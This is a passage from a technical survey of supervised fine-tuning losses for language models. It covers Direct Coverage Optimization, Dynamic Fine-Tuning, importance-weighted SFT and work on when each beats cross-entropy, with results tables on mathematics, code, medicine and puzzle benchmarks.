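| Cross-entropy | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| DCO, N = 4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
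| DCO, N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| DCO, N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

In every column, the model trained for that number of attempts does best. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the 7.8-point gain at pass@64 is unlikely to be noise, but the differences at one and four attempts could be.

Pass@1 falls even though DCO raises the probability of the right answer on any single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the same tradeoff in reinforcement learning. Training for pass@k gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. Because all prompts share the model's parameters, an update that helps with the hard prompts can make the model worse at the easy ones. Average pass@1 falls if the model loses more on the easy prompts than it gains on the hard ones.

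### Searching for proofs in Lean

For MATH problems, the checker in these tests compares each attempt with the known answer, which would not be available in real use. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because the proof assistant Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on proofs from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The model proposes one proof step at a time, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. When they applied DCO to the probability of the complete proof, the share of problems solved within 4,000 attempts on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, rose only from 37.4% to 38.7%.

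They then applied F to each step separately, using the step's own probability and replacing N with a smaller number, N_eff. This discourages the model from giving any step a probability much above 1/N_eff, so N_eff roughly sets how many alternatives the model explores at each step. With N_eff = 8, a four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 4,096, so 4,000 attempts have a reasonable chance of finding it. With N_eff = 32, the model explores more alternatives at each step and can still find two-step proofs, but the probability of the four-step proof falls to about 1 in a million.

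| Training | Attempts | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4,000 | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| Step-wise DCO, N_eff = 4 | 4,000 | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| Step-wise DCO, N_eff = 8 | 4,000 | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| Step-wise DCO, N_eff = 16 | 4,000 | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Step-wise DCO, N_eff = 32 | 4,000 | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 20,000 | 57.0% | 39.5% |
| All five models together | 20,000 | 62.2% | 43.6% |

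No single DCO model improved much on cross-entropy. Pooling the attempts of all five models produced a large gain, solving 43.6% of MiniF2F compared with 39.5% for cross-entropy with the same number of attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models searching differently, some for long proofs among few alternatives and others for short proofs among many. But separately trained models differ somewhat even when they share a loss. A comparison with a pool of five cross-entropy models trained from different random seeds would show how much of the gain comes from DCO.

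### Answers with written reasoning

Longer training does less harm, and can help, when the examples include worked solutions. In a second MATH experiment with Llama-3-8B, pass@64 with cross-entropy rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. The model's confidence in its most common answer also grew much less than in the first experiment. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating a small set of long worked solutions gave better results than training for the same number of updates on a larger set.

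DCO is harder to apply here because many lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, and p should be their total probability, which is impossible to compute exactly. Chen and colleagues estimate it during training by sampling 64 solutions to each problem and counting how many reach the right answer. They skip problems that the model solves more than 10% of the time.

| Epochs | Cross-entropy, pass@1 | DCO, pass@1 | Cross-entropy, pass@64 | DCO, pass@64 |
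|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% |

After five epochs, DCO scores 3.4 points higher than cross-entropy at pass@64 and 2.1 points lower at pass@1. Against cross-entropy's best checkpoint, its lead at pass@64 is 2.6 points. Sampling the solutions for the estimates takes about ten times as much computation as the training step itself. Unlike the version for direct answers, this one also needs a checker during training.

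Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest a substitute that requires no sampling, the probability of the one worked solution in the training data. This probability can be far smaller than the total it replaces. For a long solution, it would be so close to zero that F would stay near 1 and DCO would again act like cross-entropy. They trained their own DCO models on answers alone.

### Later versions of the idea

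DCO is useful only to developers who will sample many answers, know roughly how many, and can check them. Ousherovitch and Tewari relax the last condition by deriving a similar loss for majority voting, which needs no checker. This loss reduces the update once the right answer is likely to win the vote. With 16 votes, accuracy on MATH rose from 23.6% to 25.9%, a gain not much larger than the standard error of either figure. They also applied the approach to reinforcement learning, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) had done in a different way.

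*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to choose N or estimate p. It describes DCO as a soft filter that ignores the model's starting point, so an answer that the base model already gave 1% of the time is treated the same as one that has risen to 1% from almost zero. TailSFT instead records the base model's average loss per token on every example. At each training step, it drops the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen furthest from that baseline and applies ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. Because it averages over tokens, it can also detect progress on long answers.

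Malladi and colleagues prove that a filter of this kind, with the right threshold, covers the right answers at least as well as cross-entropy or any fixed probability cutoff. The proof assumes an idealised case in which the best possible model is the base model with its wrong answers removed. The thresholds it compares are also chosen using knowledge of the right answers, which a developer doesn't have.

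They tested the method by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on four mathematics and programming datasets. Across 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than cross-entropy in 15, while its pass@1 was higher in nine and lower in nine. On AIME problems, pass@16 rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. Pass@1 on that test also rose, from 4.2% to 13.2%, so much of the improvement came from more accurate answers rather than more varied ones. These experiments did not include DCO, so they don't show whether comparing each answer with the base model works better in practice than DCO's simpler rule.

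## Dynamic fine-tuning: weighting each token by its own probability

GEM, TOFU and Direct Coverage Optimization weaken cross-entropy where the model is confident, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weakens it most where the model gives the demonstrated token little probability. Wu and colleagues developed DFT while investigating why SFT often generalizes worse than reinforcement learning, not to preserve diversity. They looked for the reason by writing the gradients of the two methods in the same form.

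### Rewriting the SFT gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer y to a prompt with probability p(y), and a reward r(y) scores it. The average reward is Σ p(y) r(y), summed over all possible answers. Since ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇ln p(y), the gradient of the average reward is

Σ_y p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

This is the average of r(y) ∇ln p(y) over the model's own samples. A developer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

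SFT samples nothing. It simply follows ∇ln p(y*), where y* is the example answer. To get this into the same form, Wu and colleagues first write it as a sum over all answers, using an indicator 1[y = y*] that is 1 for the example and 0 for everything else. They then multiply and divide each term by p(y):

∇ln p(y*) = Σ_y p(y) × (1[y = y*] / p(y)) × ∇ln p(y)

The right-hand side is again an average over the model's samples. It matches the reinforcement learning gradient if the reward is 1/p(y*) for reproducing the example exactly and zero for any other answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem they see with unlikely tokens to the factor 1/p, which makes this implied reward larger the less probable the example is under the model.

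### Cancelling the factor

Their remedy is to multiply the loss by p, so that the implied reward is 1 for every example. For a single demonstrated token of probability p, the loss becomes

L_DFT = −sg(p) ln p

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the software uses the current value of p but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient is therefore −p × (∇p / p) = −∇p, which is the gradient of the loss −p. Implementing DFT takes one extra line of code.

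The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss would be −p ln p, whose derivative with respect to p, −ln p − 1, is positive whenever p is below 1/e (about 0.37). Gradient descent would therefore make any demonstrated token below that probability even less likely.

In the earlier four-token example, DFT cuts the push from 0.8 to 0.16. One DFT step with η = 1 raises the demonstrated token's probability from 0.2 to 0.24, compared with 0.43 under cross-entropy, and the token becomes the most likely after three steps instead of one. The delay is much longer for a token that starts out very unlikely. With a two-token vocabulary and a starting probability of 0.01, the demonstrated token becomes the more likely one after three steps under cross-entropy, but only after more than 50 under DFT.

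The loss −p is older than language models. Adding 1 to it leaves the gradient unchanged and gives 1 − p, the probability that a token drawn from the model differs from the demonstrated one. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes this as the mean absolute error loss, which handles wrong labels better than cross-entropy but can be hard to optimise, as Zhang and Sabuncu showed in 2018. For example, if a language model trained from scratch starts with 128,000 tokens at equal probability, DFT would give each demonstrated token a weight of about 0.000008. A pretrained model already gives many demonstrated tokens a high probability, so their weights are much larger from the start.

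*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) points out that both losses belong to the family (1 − p^α)/α. At α = 1 this is 1 − p, and as α approaches 0 it becomes −ln p. The token weight is p^α, so values of α between 0 and 1 give losses between the two.

### Is the factor 1/p a defect?

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that ordinary SFT has an unstable gradient. In the rewritten sum, 1/p is multiplied by p, the probability that the model samples the example, and the two cancel. Suppose p(y*) is 0.01. In 1,000 samples, the example would appear about ten times, each time with a weight of 100. The average is the same as if every sample were the example, with a weight of 1.

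A method that actually drew those samples would be very noisy, because it would learn nothing from 99 samples out of 100 and then take a huge step. SFT doesn't have this source of noise, because it reads the example from the dataset and computes its gradient directly, although *GFT* (2026), which repeats the derivation, describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with a sparse reward and high variance. The size of 1/p is also a poor guide to the size of the SFT gradient. For an answer of a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each, 1/p is about 38,000, while the magnitudes of the cross-entropy gradients on the logits of the demonstrated tokens add up to only 10.

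Wu and colleagues also compare the losses through ∇p, which shrinks as p falls. Cross-entropy's gradient is −(1/p)∇p and DFT's is −∇p, so cross-entropy amplifies unlikely tokens and DFT treats all tokens alike only relative to ∇p. With respect to the demonstrated token's logit, ∇p is p(1 − p), and multiplying it by 1/p gives the bounded gradient size of 1 − p derived earlier. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe both methods using two different averages. Averaged over the model's samples, SFT has a reward of 1/p and DFT a reward of 1. Averaged over the training data, SFT has a weight of 1 and DFT a weight of p. Which method looks uniform therefore depends on the distribution used for the average.

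Even when rewritten this way, SFT remains quite different from ordinary reinforcement learning. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, note that the text before each token still comes from the example, even if the formula averages over the model's choices for the next token. The implied reward is also unusually strict. In both SFT and DFT, it is zero for a correct solution worded differently from the example, whereas a program that checks mathematics answers rewards every solution with the right result.

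Wu and colleagues say that they use the reinforcement learning view only as a theoretical lens. It is best read as the motivation for a new weighting, which needs a separate justification. Their appendix suggests a more direct one, borrowed from Sasaki and Yamashina's (2020) work on imitation learning. The argument is that demonstrations that are hard for a model to fit are more likely to be mistakes, so the model should learn less from them. This is plausible for noisy data but not for unfamiliar material.

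### From whole answers to tokens

The derivation weights every token by the probability of the whole answer, but Wu and colleagues recommend token-level DFT, which weights each token by its own probability. In the earlier three-token answer, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The derivation gives every token a weight of 0.1, the product of the three, while token-level DFT uses the individual probabilities as the weights.

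Whole-answer weights are tiny for long answers and vary enormously. If two 300-token solutions have typical token probabilities of 0.80 and 0.82, the second is about 1,600 times as probable and would get proportionally more weight. Wu and colleagues tested whole-answer weighting on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along with a variant that uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities to remove the effect of length. The scores are averages over the five mathematics tests described below.

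| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 18.01 |
| Whole-answer weighting | 15.75 |
| Geometric-mean weighting | 17.21 |
| Token weighting (DFT) | 31.58 |

The version that follows most directly from the derivation left the model no better than before, and the geometric mean did worse than cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues justify the token version by numerical stability and by the precedent of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that also applies importance weights token by token. But the losses in the token version add up to −Σ p(y_t), so training maximises the expected number of positions at which a token sampled from the model would match the example, given the example's earlier tokens, instead of the chance of reproducing the complete answer. The large gain comes from this change of objective, which the argument about 1/p doesn't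 explain.

### Results in mathematics

For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. They tested the models on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. They sampled 16 answers to each problem at temperature 1.0 and averaged their accuracy, so the scores estimate pass@1, not pass@16.

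| Model | Base model | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT beat cross-entropy on all five models, by more than 13 points on both Qwen models. On some of the harder tests, training with cross-entropy lowered the model's score. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score fell from 6.68% to 2.48% with cross-entropy but rose to 8.56% with DFT.

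Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and DFT did better than cross-entropy at each. This suggests that DFT's advantage doesn't come only from reducing most of the updates, which a lower learning rate would also do. DFT also did better when they trained only small added matrices instead of the full network.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar advantage for DFT with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 12.61 before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, it averaged 19.15 with cross-entropy and 26.04 with DFT. With only 10,000 examples, it averaged 16.73 with cross-entropy and 27.77 with DFT, so ten times as much data did not raise DFT's average.

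The speed of the improvement supports the same conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT overtook cross-entropy's best final accuracy within 10 to 20 steps, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 examples. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so few examples, so DFT probably helps it use what it already knows more reliably.

Part of that reliability may come from sharper predictions. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that picks a bad token 1% of the time gets fewer than 1% of its solutions right, while one that does so 0.1% of the time gets 61% right. Sampling at temperature 1.0 therefore favours a loss that concentrates probability on the tokens the model considers most likely. Sampling the cross-entropy model at a lower temperature would also suppress unlikely tokens, without extra training. Both groups sampled their mathematics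 answers only at 1.0, so their results can't separate this effect from better reasoning.

Better data also narrowed the gap between cross-entropy and DFT. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three epochs on about 45,000 prompts with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, after filtering out solutions that failed an automatic check. Cross-entropy averaged 29.16 and DFT 38.19. Changing the data and the training length raised cross-entropy's score by 11 points, nearly as much as switching to DFT had on the original data.

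### Code and the comparison with GRPO

For the programming tests, Wu and colleagues trained on the best-rated answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. These prompts are general instructions, so the experiment partly measures how well a model keeps the coding skill it already has. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.2% of HumanEval problems before training, 54.9% after cross-entropy and 67.7% after DFT. On MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages, its averages were 57.8%, 57.6% and 62.3%, in the same order. DFT's gains over cross-entropy were smaller for two 3-billion-parameter models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cross-entropy did slightly better than DFT on PHP and JavaScript. On three sets of mathematics problems with images, DFT led by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

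Wu and colleagues also report that DFT outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. For that experiment, they had the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, write four answers to each of 100,000 questions. A program checked the answers and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. They then trained the model with DFT on these answers instead of the NuminaMath solutions.

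| Method | Training answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | NuminaMath solutions | 18.01 |
| DFT | NuminaMath solutions | 31.58 |
| Cross-entropy | Base model's correct answers | 23.97 |
| DFT | Base model's correct answers | 35.43 |
| PPO | New samples during training | 28.66 |
| GRPO | New samples during training | 32.00 |

When trained on the NuminaMath solutions, DFT came within half a point of GRPO without needing a checker. It scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO when trained on the model's own correct answers, although GRPO remained slightly ahead on the AIME. The comparison covers one small model and one GRPO configuration with four answers per question, so it doesn't show that DFT beats well-tuned reinforcement learning.

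Clumsy or mistaken human examples can't explain DFT's 11.5-point advantage over cross-entropy when both train on the same correct answers, because the model itself generated those answers at temperature 1.0. Cross-entropy on such data mostly teaches the model to reproduce its own distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. DFT also concentrates probability on the tokens the model already preferred, which again suggests that sharpening is a large part of the benefit.

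### Unfamiliar facts and polarised probabilities

DFT gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it should be bad at teaching a model new facts, and Wu and colleagues found that it was. They trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. Cross-entropy raised the model's accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce a model's existing predictions, and that ordinary SFT is better for teaching factual knowledge. They also advise caution when using DFT on hard examples or on subjects that are rare in the training data.

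Zhu and colleagues saw the same failure in medicine, but only with small datasets. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy over three tests. The model scored 31.4% before training. Training on 10,000 questions raised its score to 33.4% with cross-entropy but lowered it to 29.2% with DFT. With 100,000 questions, DFT did better, scoring 38.1% compared with 35.7% for cross-entropy. The subject alone therefore doesn't determine which loss is better. Li and colleagues take up this question in *Beyond Log Likelihood*.

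Wu and colleagues also measured the probabilities that fine-tuned models gave to training tokens. Cross-entropy mainly raised the lowest probabilities, while DFT left more tokens with either very high or very low ones. The lowest group consisted largely of commas and common words such as "the" and "let". Wu and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to focus training on fitting such words. *PriFT* (2026) followed one example through training and found a similar split, which it attributes to a feedback loop. Tokens with higher probabilities early in training get larger updates, which raise their weights further.

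The average push on a logit shows how DFT can actively lower a token that appears in the data. For cross-entropy it is q(k) − p(k), as shown earlier, where q(k) is the frequency of token k in the data. For DFT it is

p(k) × (q(k) − Σ_j q(j) p(j))

The sum is the chance that a token drawn from the model matches one drawn from the data. DFT pushes up tokens that are more common than this and pushes down rarer ones. In the earlier case of 60% "begin" and 40% "start", the sum is 0.52 for a model that already matches the data, so DFT pushes "begin" up by 0.048 and "start" down by the same amount. This is a reason to expect less varied answers from DFT, and average accuracy doesn't measure variety.

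### Earlier uses of the same weight

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, had already weighted tokens by their own probability. Their method, GOLD, treats the training texts as samples from an unknown distribution and corrects for the difference between that distribution and the model's by dividing the model's probability for each token by the unknown one. Pang and He assume that all N training texts are equally likely, so the denominator is constant and can be dropped. The weight is then the model's probability multiplied by a reward. If the reward is 1 for every training text, the gradient is the same as DFT's apart from practical adjustments.

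Those adjustments deal with the weakness of the loss on unlikely tokens. Pang and He started from a model already trained with cross-entropy and tried minimum weights of up to 0.2. On a task of writing questions about a passage, the simple reward raised the BLEU score from 14.2 to 15.0, and a reward based on how probable the rest of the text was raised it to 16.1. Perplexity on unseen text, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, rose from 29 to 111 with the first reward and to 158 with the second. Pang and He openly accept this increase because they wanted a model whose outputs are all good, even if it misses many of the texts people might write.

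Wu and colleagues cite GOLD and object to its assumption about the unknown distribution. They derive the same weight without that assumption. They mainly added evidence that this weight works in fine-tuning large pretrained models, without a separate reward or a minimum weight.

### Importance-weighted SFT

In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) also start from reinforcement learning but reach a different weight. They consider a dataset made by collecting answers from some source and keeping only the successful ones. If the source gives answer y with probability π(y), the model's average reward is the average of (p(y)/π(y)) r(y) over the source's answers. Since x ≥ 1 + ln x, replacing the ratio p/π with 1 + ln(p/π) gives a lower bound on that reward. Apart from constants, the bound is the average log-probability of the successful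 answers, which SFT maximises.

This supports ordinary SFT on filtered data, because raising the bound raises the guaranteed minimum reward. But the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source. When the ratio is 1, both sides equal 1. When the ratio is 3, the bound is only 2.1, and when the ratio is 0.1, the bound is −1.3.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg multiply each example's loss by q(y)/π(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training and π is the source of the answers. An answer gets more weight if q gives it a higher probability than π does. They limit and smooth these weights because the ratio can become extreme for a long answer.

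A choice between two levers illustrates the method. The left lever pays out half the time, and the right one pays out every time. If the source pulls each equally often, a third of the successful attempts are left pulls. SFT on those attempts copies this proportion and succeeds 5/6 of the time, while importance-weighted SFT learns to always pull the right lever.

Changing the example shows why the division by π matters. If the source pulls left 75% of the time, 60% of the successes are left pulls, so DFT would settle on the left lever and win only half the time. Importance weighting divides by how often the source tried each lever, so it still finds the better lever. Qin and Springenberg point out that the model ends up with a single action either way, and warn that unbounded weights can make training discard too much of the data.

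The source's probabilities are often unavailable. When Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, they used the starting model in place of the source. The weights then begin near 1, so an answer doesn't get a low weight just because it was unlikely at the start, as it would with DFT. But the weights no longer correct exactly for how often the source chose each answer.

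The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 56.7% for a published model trained by ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%, and on MATH-500 the two models scored almost the same. A variant that weights each token separately scored 63.3% on the AIME and only equalled ordinary SFT on GPQA. For DFT, by contrast, nearly all the gain came from weighting tokens instead of whole answers.

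When Wu and colleagues compared DFT with importance-weighted SFT on their own mathematics tests, DFT had the higher average on four of the five models. On the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, importance-weighted SFT led by 39.6 to 37.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT led by 31.6 to 30.3, but a second table in the same paper gives DFT's score as 30.7, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that DFT is better. Importance weighting also requires keeping a second model in memory.

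Zhu and colleagues show that whole-answer DFT corresponds to Qin and Springenberg's bound with a particular choice of q. They prove that this bound is tighter than the one for ordinary SFT whenever the model assigns different probabilities to the training examples. They also find that the bound deteriorates during training, because q concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability, so the model learns from fewer and fewer examples.

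## When the base model's knowledge decides which loss works better

DFT raised scores in mathematics but lowered accuracy on the factual questions of Natural Questions, so neither DFT nor cross-entropy is better for every task. *Beyond Log Likelihood* argues that the right choice depends on how well pretraining has prepared the base model for the task. The paper tests this on mathematics, medicine and a kind of puzzle that the models had probably never seen.

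### One formula for both losses

The losses they compare all have the form

f(p) = (1 − p^a) / a

where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. The family runs from cross-entropy, as a approaches 0, to DFT at a = 1.

The token weight, −p f′(p), is p^a, so the push on the demonstrated token's logit is

push = p^a (1 − p)

| Loss | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (a → 0) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
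| DFT (a = 1) | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| a = 10 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy pushes the unlikely token 19 times as hard as the likely one, while DFT pushes both equally. The push is strongest when the token's probability is a/(a + 1), which is 0 for cross-entropy (a = 0), 0.5 for DFT (a = 1) and 0.91 for a = 10.

Whether a loss counts as prior-leaning or prior-averse depends on the probability threshold that separates likely from unlikely tokens, which Li and colleagues don't fix. If the threshold is 0.5 and all probabilities are equally common, three quarters of cross-entropy's push comes from tokens below it. DFT's push is split evenly between tokens above and below the threshold, so DFT is prior-leaning mainly by comparison with cross-entropy.

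### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

The "model-capability continuum" ranks tasks by how much useful knowledge the base model has for them. Li and colleagues measure this by the average probability the base model gives to the tokens of the training answers. This average was about 0.8 for worked mathematics solutions, 0.5 to 0.6 for medical reasoning and mostly 0.01 for figure-font puzzles, which show text as large letters built from keyboard characters.

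They trained for one epoch on each task. Below, the mathematics score is the average over five tests, the medical score is the average over ten, and the puzzle score is the share of puzzles answered exactly right.

| Task | Model | Average probability | Base model | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
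| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

DFT clearly outperformed cross-entropy in mathematics but did worse on the puzzles. In medicine, their average scores differed by less than two points for all four models tested, although with LLaMA-3.1-8B, DFT scored 13 points higher on one test and 10 points lower on another.

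The puzzle result depends mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, because the other three models solved fewer than 1.4% of the puzzles with either loss. Qwen2.5-7B's similarity score, which gives credit for nearly correct answers, rose from 44.9 to 82.5 with cross-entropy and fell to 10.2 with DFT.

DFT's failure there looks like a failure to learn the training data. After training on the puzzles, the cross-entropy model gave the training tokens a higher average probability than the DFT model did. Minimising 1 − p means maximising that average, so DFT did worse than cross-entropy at DFT's own objective. This may be because, at a probability of 0.01, DFT's gradient is a hundredth of cross-entropy's. The results for intermediate losses fit this explanation. On the puzzles, the best of the tested values of a was the lowest, 0.1, and accuracy fell quickly as a approached 1. In mathematics, accuracy rose until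 a was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10.

The average probability is an imperfect measure of capability. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.80 but scored below 1% on the mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the text before them, even for a model that couldn't have found the solution.

Li and colleagues also looked for the pattern in other tasks. On a test of knowledge and reasoning in seven languages that are rare in pretraining data, such as Wolof and Yoruba, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% when fine-tuned with cross-entropy and 11.5% with DFT. In programming, where their base model was strong, DFT averaged 77.8% and cross-entropy 74.7%.

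For general instructions, they compared the answers of the two fine-tuned models directly. DFT's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 41.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model to 49.6% with 7 billion and 57.5% with 14 billion. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 for the smallest model to 0.000001 for the largest, so size may not explain the whole trend, although they present this as a test in which only the model's size changes.

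### Removing the unlikely tokens

DFT differs from cross-entropy at every probability, so its success in mathematics doesn't show which tokens matter. To find out, Li and colleagues left every demonstrated token with a probability below 0.2 out of the loss and trained on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.16 with this thresholded loss, 36.51 with DFT and 22.67 with ordinary cross-entropy. The thresholded loss came within a point of DFT on the other three mathematics models. Most of DFT's advantage therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of unlikely tokens, and little from its lower weights for moderately likely ones.

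In a second experiment, Li and colleagues ranked the training tokens by the probability the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gave them. Training on only the top 10% worked better than ordinary cross-entropy on all tokens, where the bottom 10% caused most of the damage. They conclude that unlikely tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model.

The difference in decoding methods is another possible explanation. The top 10% must be tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly, so it can learn very little mathematics from them. Training on them can still make its predictions sharper, which helps when a test samples answers at temperature 1.0, as the mathematics test did. The medical and puzzle tests used greedy decoding, where sharpness matters much less. The continuum's three main tasks therefore differ in decoding method as well as in the models' prior knowledge.

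Tests by Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. They fine-tuned three of the models that Li and colleagues used, on the same mathematics dataset but with different numbers of examples and some different learning rates, and used greedy decoding. The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500 alongside Li and colleagues' results at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Temperature 1.0: cross-entropy | Temperature 1.0: DFT | Greedy: cross-entropy | Greedy: DFT |
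|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 25.3% | 24.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.5% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 65.4% |

With greedy decoding, DFT kept its lead only on the largest Qwen model. On 83 AMC competition problems, cross-entropy led on all three models. The training runs were not identical, so the table doesn't show the exact effect of temperature, but it casts doubt on the idea that DFT is generally better wherever the base model is strong.

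### What the theory assumes

Li and colleagues also prove that the loss that works better at one end of the continuum works worse at the other. They compare how quickly, at the very start of training, each loss raises the chance that a token sampled from the model matches the true one. The proof does not cover how the losses compare at the end of training.

For a weak base model, the analysis assumes that every token in the vocabulary has the same probability. For a strong one, it assumes that the true token and the training token together have a probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. It also assumes that each context has exactly one true next token, and simplifies the network so that its internal structure favours neither loss.

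The theorem's result for strong models also requires that at least a certain fraction of the training tokens be wrong. Cross-entropy's gradient is DFT's multiplied by 1/p. If every training token is the true one, both losses move the model in the same direction and cross-entropy moves it faster, so DFT can do better only when cross-entropy's larger steps often go towards wrong tokens. For weak models, cross-entropy does better unless nearly all the training tokens are wrong.

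An experiment with OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, shows how much label errors matter. Two Qwen2.5 models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained them once with the correct labels and once with some of the labels altered.

| Model | Correct labels: cross-entropy | Correct labels: DFT | Altered labels: cross-entropy | Altered labels: DFT |
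|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | 86.2% | 27.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.0% | 93.4% | 27.0% | 91.6% |

Li and colleagues place the version with correct labels at the weak end of the continuum and the altered version at the strong end. But both versions use the same base models and questions, so the models' knowledge can't explain the reversal. The continuum thus combines two conditions, a base model that predicts well and unreliable training answers. A developer with a strong model and clean data may still do better with cross-entropy.

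### How much data, and how hard

The amount of data can also change which loss works better. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used artificial school arithmetic problems in which the number of operations sets the difficulty. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 8 operations to teach it the format. They then fine-tuned it on problems of a chosen difficulty and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations.

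Training on easy problems with cross-entropy improved the model on easy tests and made it worse on hard ones. Training on very hard problems made it worse at every level if there were too few examples. The best difficulty for the training problems therefore rose with dataset size.

DFT followed the same pattern but was less sensitive to difficulty. It beat cross-entropy when the problems were too hard for a small dataset. As the dataset grew, DFT stopped improving sooner than cross-entropy, which overtook it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to DFT's emphasis on tokens that are already easy for the model, which limits both overfitting and how well the model can learn complex material.

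The base model stayed the same here, but which loss worked better still changed, so the continuum needs at least one more dimension. The change may not always go in this direction. In the medical experiment by Zhu and colleagues, DFT did worse than cross-entropy with 10,000 examples and better with 100,000.

### Long chains of reasoning

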